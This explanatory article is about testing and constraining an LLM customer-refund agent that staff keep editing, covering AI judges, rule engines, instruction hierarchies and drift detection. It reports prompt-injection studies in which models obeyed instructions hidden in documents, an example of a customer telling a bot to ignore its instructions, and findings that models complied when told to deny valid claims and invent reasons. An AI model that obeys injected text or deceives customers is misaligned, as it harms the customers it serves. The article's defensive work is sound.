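Code can grade most of the refund agent's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using code wherever practical and checking what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A program can find the refund in the payment records and compare it with the order. Someone has to read the conversation to decide whether the agent promised money without paying it or invented a policy. A team with thousands of conversations will usually give that work to a language model, called an AI judge.

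The judge's mistakes can hide a change. Suppose it catches 90% of false promises but also flags 2% of acceptable conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the effect. If f is the true failure rate, the judge flags this share on average:

flagged = 0.90 × f + 0.02 × (1 − f)

When f is 1%, the judge flags 2.9% of conversations, and when f is 2%, it flags 3.8%. The true rate has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by less than a third. The retailer would need about 6,500 conversations per version to detect the difference, compared with 2,300 if people graded perfectly. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

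f = (flagged − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

To use it, staff have to grade some conversations by hand and measure how often the judge is wrong. If they estimate the 2% from 200 acceptable conversations, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate they want to measure. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in the pass mark, so a poorly checked judge makes it harder for an agent to pass.

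When two versions are compared, the judge may make different mistakes on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges on biology questions and found that both were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then give high confidence in the wrong winner. An edit that makes the refund agent warmer could have this effect if the judge is lenient toward polite answers, so staff should grade a sample from both versions by hand.

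A judge can also apply the wrong definition. In one round of the *Enmo Safety* experiments, the judge had to decide whether a model had obeyed an instruction hidden in a document it was summarizing. It counted summaries that only mentioned the instruction as obeying it. Khan and colleagues found this error by reading the failures. After they corrected it, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no hidden instructions under any version, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the grading error.

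### Tests that editors learn to pass

An editor who keeps rewording an instruction until it passes a test will end up with wording fitted to that test. In one experiment, Mitra and Mahmud gave their software the test questions while it rewrote a prompt, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the questions. Across their main runs, rewriting raised scores by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on new ones.

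Small test sets make this problem worse. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 cases right, but their scores on 120 new cases differed by more than eight percentage points. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), prompts that check medical notes gained five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gains disappeared on 47 others. One clause that passed the gate in *Enmo Safety* even began with the words "For benchmark tool-use tasks".

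The usual protection is a held-out set, a group of tests that nobody uses while writing the edit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends adding new cases periodically. At the retailer, an engineer could hide 500 conversations from the support team and report only whether an edit passed. But if the team submits ten wordings and releases the one that passes, it has still used the hidden set to choose. After a few failures, the engineer should replace the cases.

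### Who writes the test for a new rule?

Old tests don't cover a new rule. None of the 500 January customers in the test set mentioned a courier strike, so the agent could pass every test and still handle every strike claim badly.

Anthropic suggests that product managers, customer-success staff and salespeople write test cases, because they are closest to the users. It also says that two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes. The courier-strike sentence fails that standard. Suppose a customer returns a lamp on day 44 and says that the strike delayed the parcel by two days. One support worker might give a refund out of sympathy, while another might allow only the two extra days. The team leader has to decide which is right before anyone can write the test, and would then probably write a better instruction.

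For each new rule, the team should test cases where the rule applies and cases where it doesn't. If every test customer qualifies for extra time to request a refund, an agent that refunds everyone will pass every test. The person who proposed the rule can supply the first examples, but a second person who knows the refund policy should add cases the first didn't think of. An engineer can then automate the tests and keep technical faults, such as timeouts, out of the results, because they don't show that the agent broke a rule.

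More test cases come from mistakes the agent makes in live use. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a lesson on testing agents automatically, advises the team responsible for an incident to write a test for it and keep that test permanently.

### What the tests cost

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that checking one change to a complex agent could cost $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and $5 to $15 per run. Simple agents are far cheaper to test. The paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run. If a simulated refund conversation costs ten cents, running 2,300 conversations on each of two versions costs $460.

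A small test run first can catch a severe fault. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. If an edit makes the agent fail 10% of the time, the chance that 50 conversations all pass is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In an example from the lesson on automatic testing, someone at an insurer shortens a programming agent's instructions and deletes a line that forbids logging full responses. The deletion looks safe because other software removes fields marked as personal data, but the agent then logs an unmarked free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. A single test blocks the change.

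Stopping early saves money on larger tests. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, updates a running total after each conversation. To decide between failure rates of 1% and 2%, it adds 0.69 for a failure and subtracts about 0.01 for a success. The edit fails if the total reaches 2.77 and passes if it falls to −1.56. Those limits give roughly a 5% chance of failing an agent whose true failure rate is 1%, and a 20% chance of passing one whose rate is 2%.

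An agent with no failures passes after 154 conversations. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 430 on average, compared with about 790 in a fixed-length test. A team can't get this reduction by checking a fixed-length test every hour and stopping when the result looks good, because each check is another opportunity for the agent to pass by luck.

### A schedule for the refund agent

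The retailer can match the tests to the class of edit. The schedule below assumes ten cents per simulated conversation and a correlation of 0.5 between versions. Every edit except a pre-approved one starts with a quick test of 50 cases.

| Edit | Tests | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved value, such as a 45-day refund window | Code tests that allow a refund on day 45 and reject one on day 46 | 0 | Almost nothing |
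| Planned edit, such as adding lamps | 500 undue claims about lamps, with no more than five paid | 550 | $55 |
| Free text, added or deleted | 300 injury reports with no missed transfer; 300 cases about the new or deleted rule; 2,000 undue and 500 valid claims on both versions | 5,650 | $565 |
| New tool | The free-text tests, plus new ones for the tool | More than 5,650 | More than $565 |
| Emergency instruction | The quick test before release; the free-text tests by the next working day | 5,650 | $565 |
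| New model version | The free-text tests, plus 500 conversations for each of 16 combinations of settings | 13,650 | $1,365 |

With a limit of five undue refunds for lamps, an agent with January's rate of 0.6% would pass about 92% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 2% would pass only about 7% of the time. The 2,000 undue claims are roughly enough to detect a doubling of January's rate. The 500 valid claims fill a gap in the January test and could reveal a rise in wrongful refusals from 5% to 10%.

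The 16 combinations cover every pair of values for the refund ceiling, refund window and tone. New free text can change how the agent behaves at any of these settings, so the retailer should also rerun all 16 once a month, which costs 800 dollars. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends retesting after major changes to the reference documents. If marketing rewrites the returns policy, the retailer should treat that as a free-text edit.

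Testing a free-text edit every week would cost about $29,000 a year. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 undue claims a month and the average refund is $60. An edit that doubled the failure rate from 0.6% to 1.2% would then cost an extra $3,600 a month, so one full test costs about as much as five days of undetected losses. A smaller shop might collect its edits and test them together once a month. If the combined version failed, the shop would have to remove the edits one at a time to find the cause.

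Some results will be unclear even after 5,650 conversations, so Bhardwaj uses "inconclusive" as a third outcome alongside pass and fail. The retailer should decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result, because a team leader with customers waiting will be tempted to count it as a pass. If an edit could lead the agent to pay more refunds, the retailer should keep the old wording until a longer test gives a clear result. The retailer can apply an edit that passes to 5% of conversations first, then wait long enough for some gift returns and injury reports to arrive before extending it.

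## Can limits outside the editable text hold whatever staff write?

Even careful testing will sometimes pass a bad instruction. A fixed limit protects against such instructions because code, permissions or the model's training enforce it, and the domain editor can't change it. Suppose a team leader types "If a customer is upset, refund the whole order at once" into the free-text box. A customer then complains about a scratched $340 armchair, and the agent tries to refund the full price, although the approved ceiling is $200.

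### In the payment service

The model can't move money itself. It outputs a request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount, and the program code passes this to the payment service. If the service checks the amount against a limit of 200 before paying, it rejects any larger request and the agent receives an error. The prompt can't affect this check because the service never receives it. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the model's output is unchecked input, which the service either handles validly or rejects.

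The refund ceiling is also one of the five fields the support team can edit. If the service takes its limit from that field, a team leader can raise it to 400 and the armchair refund goes through. Engineers therefore have to set a maximum in the service itself and allow only lower values in the field.

The service also has to add up refunds on the same order, because an agent that receives an error for 340 dollars may try two refunds of 170. If R is the amount already refunded on the order and a is the new amount, the service should pay only if:

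R + a ≤ 200

The service can check anything in its records, such as the delivery date or whether the refund is going to the original card, but not whether the armchair is scratched.

The payment software can block a refund, but the agent may already have written "I've refunded your 340 dollars" to the customer when the error arrives. To prevent this, engineers can have the payment software send every confirmation itself and transfer the customer to a person whenever it rejects an amount.

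### In a rule engine between the agent and its tools

The retailer's human staff may use the same payment service and have permission to pay more than 200 dollars, so the right limit depends on who makes the request. A rule engine is a program that can take this into account. It compares a description of a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, gets a decision from the engine before it passes on a request.

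Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing such rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action and specifies who it applies to, which tool the action uses and any conditions, such as a maximum amount. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. If the only permit rule covers refunds of up to 200 dollars, the engine denies the 340-dollar request, and the payment service never receives it.

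Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, does the same job with rules written in a language called Rego. The gateway sends it the request details as structured data and acts on the result, which can contain more than a yes or no, such as the reason for a refusal. Denial isn't automatic, so rule writers usually add a line that makes it the default.

AWS uses Cedar in a product for companies that run agents, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March. The model can't get around the check, but according to AWS, the check covers only the tool traffic that engineers route through the gateway. An engineer who connects the refund tool directly to the agent removes the limit without changing a rule. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, administrators can also run a rule in log-only mode, which records the engine's decision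 without enforcing it. This is useful for a trial, but if someone forgets to turn on enforcement afterward, the 340-dollar refund goes through. The retailer should therefore keep the check in the payment service as well.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't limit a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions, for example to require approval before a payment or cap the total paid within an hour.

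These rules are easy to get wrong. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer up to 5,000 dollars in total, and it requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers counts zero dollars each time and allows all three, for a total of 6,000 dollars. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it reaches 6,000 dollars at the third request and denies it.

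AWS's tools for mathematically analyzing Cedar rules don't work on Dogwood's conditions about past actions. AgentCore also keeps a separate history for each session, so a rule could stop the agent from splitting the armchair refund within one conversation, but probably not across two.

### When business staff write the rules

AWS advertises that security, compliance and operations teams can write these rules in ordinary language, which its software converts to Cedar. The product's instructions include a command that generates a rule from the sentence "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". Staff can describe AWS's rules about past actions in the same way. A skeptic could reasonably object that this only moves the problem, because the agent's limits are now also sentences written by business staff.

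The objection is right that the rules are configuration and need their own review, but they are easier to review than a prompt. The sentence is only a draft. The engine follows the Cedar rule, which always gives the same decision for the same request. A reviewer can try $199, $200 and $201 to find exactly where the limit is. No such test can establish what the agent will do with the instruction "refund the whole order at once".

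The reviewer has to read or test the rule itself, because it may not match the written requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500. The engine would therefore deny a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Another mismatch might allow a refund that the requirement forbids.

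AWS describes software checks that compare a generated rule with the tool's definition and flag rules that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. These checks could catch a rule that allows every refund. But a $1,000 refund limit is a valid rule, and software can't detect that the retailer's finance department agreed to $200 unless somebody has written that down.

A new rule can also undo an old one. One matching permit is enough to allow a refund, so adding a permit for refunds under 1,000 dollars removes the limit set by an existing permit for refunds under 200 dollars. Reviewers can prevent this by writing the limit as a forbid rule, which overrides every permit.

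| Refund requested | Permit up to 200 | Permit up to 200, and permit under 1,000 | Both permits, and forbid above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 dollars | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 340 dollars | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| 1,200 dollars | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The retailer could let operations staff add permits but allow only engineers and the finance department to change the forbid rule. Operations staff would then be unable to change the ceiling, though engineers and finance still could. Changes to the forbid rule, the gateway's connections and the log-only setting all need approval from two people and need to be recorded in the baseline.

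### When a language model does the checking

Some limits depend on what a message means. A customer can report an injury in any words ("the chair gave way and I'm at the hospital"), so a rule about amounts can't catch it. The rule for escalating such reports is in the same prompt as the free-text box, where any edit might weaken it.

The retailer can move the rule out of the prompt by having a second model read each customer message first. This model uses an instruction that support staff can't edit to score how likely each message is to report an injury. If the score is above a threshold, code transfers the customer to a person. AWS's gateway can already act on such scores. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows content checks that return a number from 0 to 1, which a policy compares with a threshold.

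Since the second model never receives the text in the free-text box, editing that text can't change its scores. The results of a test on 300 injury reports would stay valid until someone changed the checking model, its instruction or the threshold, or until customers began to describe injuries differently. But the check can still miss a report, even if it caught all 300 in the test.

A checking model can also judge the agent's proposed actions. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own company's product. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent might use a tool unsafely, 80 in each of five fields, and ran four models through all of them under four conditions. One condition had no checks on the agent. In another, the product judged only the agent's text and blocked the tool if the text failed. In the other two, the product judged the proposed tool call before it ran,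 and one of these also let the agent revise a blocked plan.

| What the product checked | Unsafe tool calls, average of four models | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 16.8% | 8.0% |
| The agent's text | 8.1% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| The proposed call | 7.7% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| The proposed call, with revision | 7.1% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The headline 33% reduction in unsafe calls includes the effect of the chance to revise. Checking the call alone reduced them by 27%. The benefit of revision and the difference between checking text and checking calls were both small enough to be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the text worked much better, which Verma and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to refuse in words when it also refuses to act.

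Results varied by field. Unsafe calls in health-care data fell to zero with revision, and those in file and database work fell from 21.5% to 10.5%. In system administration, they fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%, a difference of about 16 runs out of 320 per condition, which could be due to chance. Unsafe financial transactions rose from 4.5% to 6.5% when the product checked only text.

The checks wrongly blocked about 2% of actions. None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe call with another, but with so few cases the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The effect on useful work is harder to judge because the paper's text reports task completion of about 71% under every condition, while a chart shows 34% to 38%.

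All of the agents had a neutral system prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how the checks would perform after an edit that encouraged unsafe actions. Even in the product's best average result, two-thirds of the unsafe calls remained. It would be a useful addition for the refund agent, for example to flag a refund whose explanation doesn't match the conversation, but it can't replace a check that compares the refund amount with 200.

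### In the model's training

Model developers train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out five levels of authority:

- root: rules from OpenAI that nobody else can override
- system: rules from OpenAI that can vary between products or groups of users
- developer: instructions from the company that builds on the model
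- user: instructions from the person in the conversation
- guideline: defaults that context alone can change

Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer orders a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the bot should decline. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 revision with the previous version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. But the rule on controlling an action's side effects moved down from a root rule to a user-level default.

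In the armchair example, the ranking protects the retailer from its customer but not from its own staff. The 200-dollar ceiling and the new sentence about upset customers are both in the developer's message, so neither outranks the other. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the vendor's instructions normally have the same rank. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to consider the overall purpose of the instructions and to be cautious about actions that are hard to reverse. A well-trained model might therefore transfer the customer to a person, but the ranking doesn't require it to keep to 200 dollars.

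A vendor could try to fix this by sending the support team's text as a user message, below the engineers' instructions. But the customer's messages would then rank equally with the support team's. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so a customer might override the returns policy by contradicting it. The engineers would need to state in the developer message that the support team's text takes priority over the customer's.

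Training can enforce a limit whatever staff write, but only if the model's developer chose that limit. Under the *Model Spec*, a business can't authorize its agent to print the full text of a copyrighted book or to help with serious crimes. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that an explicit instruction can override. The developer's rules may therefore allow a support writer to tell the agent to say that a denied refund is still with Finance, unless the lie breaks a higher rule, such as the one against violating the law.

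Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, also ranks instructions by source, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (businesses that build on Claude), then users. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a trusted employer and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator writes, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and refuse to manipulate users against their interests or to violate consumer protection law. These rules would cover an instruction to invent a returns policy, but not an overpayment, which costs only the retailer.

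Models follow these rankings imperfectly. The October 2026 *Model Spec* still warns that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Its own tests show broad improvement from older models to newer ones.

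Two sets of tests from early 2025 included ordinary conflicts between instructions, with no attacker. IHEval, a benchmark with 3,538 examples from nine tasks, covered both these conflicts and deliberate attacks, such as instructions planted in a tool's output. Every model did much worse when instructions of different rank conflicted than when they agreed, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Geng and colleagues gave six models a system prompt and a user message with contradictory formatting instructions, such as different languages or lengths. The models often favored a particular kind of instruction regardless of which message contained it.

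Newer models do better. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that additional training had raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests of instruction priority from 84% to 94%. Some of those tests involved deliberate attacks, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may be lower than 6%. All of these experiments measured conflicts between instructions of different ranks, not between two lines written by the same business.

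In the customer-service experiment described earlier, models usually complied when told to deny a customer's valid claim and invent a reason. The retailer therefore can't assume that training will stop a model from following a dishonest instruction, even where the developer's published rules prohibit it.

### Harm without a forbidden action

A limit on payments does not restrict what the agent tells customers. If the agent tells a customer that she can return a lamp for up to a year, no tool runs, so the payment service and the rule engine have nothing to check. The retailer may still have to pay. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement discount after travel. The retailer can lower this risk by having software insert the refund window from the structured setting whenever the agent quotes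 the policy, but the model can still write a misleading sentence around it.

Tone can cost customers money in the same way. If a support manager types "Remind customers that most damage claims fail", some people with valid claims will give up before the agent requests a refund. The agent will then request fewer refunds, though every log entry will comply with the rules. A limit that forbids actions can't make the agent take an action it should take. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to let Dogwood rules require that something eventually happen. Until then, the retailer could put a claim form beside the chat window and have code pay the claims that clearly qualify, so that discouraged customers have another way to claim.

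Many permitted payments can also add up to a large loss. Suppose an edit leads the agent to pay 10% of undue claims instead of 0.6%. With 10,000 undue claims a month and an average refund of 60 dollars, the extra cost is 56,400 dollars a month, or about 1,880 a day, even if no single refund exceeds 200 dollars. If the agent normally pays 5,000 dollars a day, a daily cap of 8,000 would not stop it, because the new total is about 6,880. A cap of 6,000 would stop it, but would also delay valid refunds on a busy day or during a courier strike.

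## How does a team notice that the running agent is no longer the one it reviewed?

By the end of June, the retailer's agent could be paying several times as many unwarranted refunds as in January while staying within its 200-dollar limit and every other fixed limit. To detect this, the retailer has to compare the running agent with the one its reviewers approved. System administrators have faced the same problem with servers for decades, and hospitals face it with the rules that determine when their software warns a doctor.

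### Where the term comes from

A company may set up 300 servers identically. Then one administrator installs an urgent fix on a single machine, another changes a setting on ten, and neither records the change. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, described this drift from the baseline and judged that nearly every large company had the problem. They suggested asking staff how they change live machines, how they make the same changes on new ones, and how they update machines that were down at the time. If the answers differ, the machines have probably diverged.

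Morris (2012), in *Configuration Drift*, used the term that became standard, though he thought he had probably picked it up from others. By "configuration drift" he meant servers becoming more and more different from one another. According to Infrastructure as Code's *Snowflakes as Code*, the term now means a difference between a system's written description and what is running. The newer meaning suits the refund agent because the retailer has only one such agent.

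Administrators have two main remedies. *Configuration Synchronization* describes running software that repeatedly applies the recorded settings, so that the next run undoes a change someone made outside it. Morris warns that this software manages only part of a machine, because teams automate the most important areas and leave gaps. *Phoenix Server* recommends rebuilding each server from scratch at regular intervals, which removes changes that nobody recorded.

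The retailer could use both remedies. If a nightly job restores the five fields from the approved version, an unapproved edit to them lasts a day at most. But the job would miss a rewritten help article, because that isn't one of the fields. Engineers could also build a fresh copy of the agent from the records every month and run the same tests on the copy and the running agent. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the records probably omit something.

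### Five ways an agent drifts

- Someone edits the agent outside the procedure. For example, an engineer fixes an urgent problem in the live prompt and forgets to record it.
- Staff make many small edits, all of them approved.
- The provider changes the model under the same prompt, which can alter behavior that no instruction covers.
- Reference documents or memory change. Marketing may rewrite the returns page, or the agent may store a misleading note about a past refund.
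- Customers use the agent differently, as they would during a courier strike.

In the last three cases, the settings page can stay exactly as the reviewers left it.

### Twenty small edits

Suppose twenty approved edits each add 0.2 percentage points to the share of undue claims that an agent pays, raising it from 1% to 5%. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula for separate samples, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

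| Comparison with the baseline | Failure rates | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| After one edit | 1.0% and 1.2% | 42,700 |
| After five edits | 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,300 |
| After ten edits | 1.0% and 3.0% | 770 |
| After twenty edits | 1.0% and 5.0% | 280 |

A team that compares each version only with its predecessor would need at least 42,700 conversations to detect each edit's effect. The last edit, which raises the failure rate from 4.8% to 5.0%, would require about 183,000 because results vary more by chance at higher failure rates. With 2,000 conversations per version, the team has about a 9% chance of detecting the first edit's effect. If it compares the sixth version with the baseline instead, it has about an 86% chance of detecting the edits' combined effect.

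The retailer therefore needs to compare each new version with the baseline to detect gradual change, and with its predecessor to find which edit caused a sudden jump. One run of the new version is enough for both comparisons if the team has kept the earlier results.

The provider may eventually withdraw the model that the baseline used, so the retailer should store the baseline's test conversations as well as its scores. If the AI judge changes, staff can have the new judge grade the old conversations too. The reviewers should avoid making every approved version the new baseline, because each version would then be compared only with its predecessor. When they replace the baseline after a full review, they can keep an absolute limit, such as 2% of undue claims.

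### Alert rules in hospitals

Hospital record software offers the best-documented precedent for an agent that domain staff keep editing. It uses rules to show alerts to doctors and nurses. One rule might suggest a thyroid test for any patient who has taken a certain heart drug for a year without being tested. Clinical staff and analysts edit these rules for years, and the rules depend on drug lists and codes that other people maintain. The rules are easier to check than an agent's instructions because a rule normally gives the same result for the same patient record.

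In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the effects by comparing the number of alerts during each fault with the number expected from other periods.

| Alert | What went wrong | How people noticed | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | The alert failed during a demonstration | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts |
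| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that were never true | Researchers later charted the history of all 201 active alerts | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade contained a bug | Users complained immediately | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | Users complained almost immediately | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

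Probably far fewer patients were affected, since one alert can appear many times for the same person. Users complained quickly about extra alerts, such as reminders to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but the two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years.

The amiodarone fault was especially hard to see. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients didn't qualify for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

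The lead-test fault resembles an edit made outside the procedure. Staff had to record each rule change by hand in a separate database, which contained no entry for this rule after 2006. An automatic log showed someone had edited the rule, but the researchers could not reconstruct the sequence of changes because the log had a bug. They found the two added conditions, which concerned the child's sex and smoking status, only by restoring old backup tapes. They suspect the editor meant to change another rule. Someone later removed the conditions, also without recording the change.

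The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one such fault, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, but only nine from ongoing tests and six from performance reports. The sample wasn't representative, and officers who had seen a fault may have been more likely to reply.

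Later work found similar faults elsewhere. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a rule mishandled how patients took a drug, for example by treating eye drops like pills. User comments exposed three of the faults, all involving alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have. One user wrote, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" An audit exposed another fault, in a tool that recruited patients for a study.

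One of the nine faults arose without any edit to the rule. A hospital's software displayed an alert suggesting treatment for smokers unless they already took a drug for quitting, such as varenicline. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the hospital's drug list automatically included it. As a result, the alert did not appear for smokers who used the spray for their eyes. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. The paper doesn't report how staff noticed the other four faults, or how long any of the nine lasted.

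*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic search at the Mayo Clinic. The team screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user, using records from January to June 2023. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and looked for sudden changes. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. They showed charts of the top alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, which could review them all in one session.

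Three of the eleven alerts had risen sharply. The panel didn't recognize one, an alert about patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection, so the researchers interviewed technical and clinical staff separately. The technical staff found no error in the rule and no change to the software. The rise in April coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19, and most of it came from one site, where many nurses were new and thought the alert wasn't part of their job. The researchers recommended showing it only to infection-control administrators. This is a clear case of changed use, but a search that starts with the most overridden alerts is unlikely to find one that has stopped firing.

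### When memory grows

An agent with memory changes a little with every note it stores. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) tested whether ordinary notes, with no attacker involved, make an agent less safe over time. In one of its examples, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about treatment, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

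Counting errors over time isn't enough to show that memory causes them. In one test, researchers ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Errors accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

To separate the two effects, the researchers varied only the agent's memory. They saved a copy after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it store anything during the tests. They also ran every request with no memory, and counted an error only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and contained unsafe material traceable to a stored note.

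The error rate generally rose as memory grew. In two simulated workplaces, it reached about 30% to 50% with designs that searched widely through old notes, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a design that favored recent notes. The researchers had chosen requests that caused errors in a pilot run, so these rates are weak evidence of how often errors would occur in normal use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

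The same pattern appeared in agents that work with a user's files and passwords. Error rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, although each test used only 20 requests. No agent flagged its own unsafe behavior.

The retailer can run its fixed refund cases once with a copy of the agent's current memory and once with no memory, and attribute any consistent difference to the memory. If the difference grows, engineers can delete older entries or let the agent retrieve only recent ones.

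### Comparing fingerprints

A fingerprint, or checksum, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file almost certainly changes the code. The retailer can store a fingerprint of every approved part and have software compare it each hour with the fingerprint of the running version. This check could have exposed the extra conditions in the lead-test rule within an hour instead of years later.

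The list of parts should cover the tests and the whole baseline, including the help articles and the gateway's rules and connections. The software has to read what the agent actually uses, because a check of the settings page would miss an instruction that other code adds before the text reaches the model, as happened when an update restored old instructions to Grok in July 2025.

A matching fingerprint shows only that a part is the same as the approved version. It can't reveal the combined effect of twenty approved edits, because each one matches what was approved. Memory changes too often for comparing fingerprints to be useful, and the retailer can't calculate a fingerprint of a model that runs on a provider's computers. The table shows which checks can reveal each kind of drift.

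| Kind of drift | Fingerprints | Fixed tests on a schedule | Counts from live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit outside the procedure | Yes | If the effect is large enough | If the effect is large enough |
| Many approved edits | No | Yes, in a comparison with the baseline | Possibly, but the change is gradual |
| New model version | Only if the version name changes | Yes | If the effect is large enough |
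| Changed documents or memory | Documents only | Yes, if the tests use the current documents and memory | If the effect is large enough |
| Changed use | No | No | Yes |

Fixed tests can't detect a change in how customers use the agent, because the test customers never change. For the same reason, they can help find the cause of a change in live results. If the agent pays more refunds in live use while its test results stay the same, the customers have probably changed. If the test results change too, the agent itself has probably changed.

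### Fixed tests on a schedule

A very cheap test can show that a provider has changed its model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its answer. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the previous 24.

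Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They found none on the 19 endpoints from OpenAI, while 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two didn't answer, and two declined to share details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Hourly checks with this method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's price, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a short mathematics test.

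The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the working endpoints on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model can change which one it outputs. Suitable prompts were found for most of the 131 endpoints tested. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

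Neither test can show whether a change matters to customers, so if either detects one, the retailer should run its full tests for a new model. It should also spread the checks through the day, because a fault may affect only some requests. The 2026 paper cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even then, a single request would probably have missed them.

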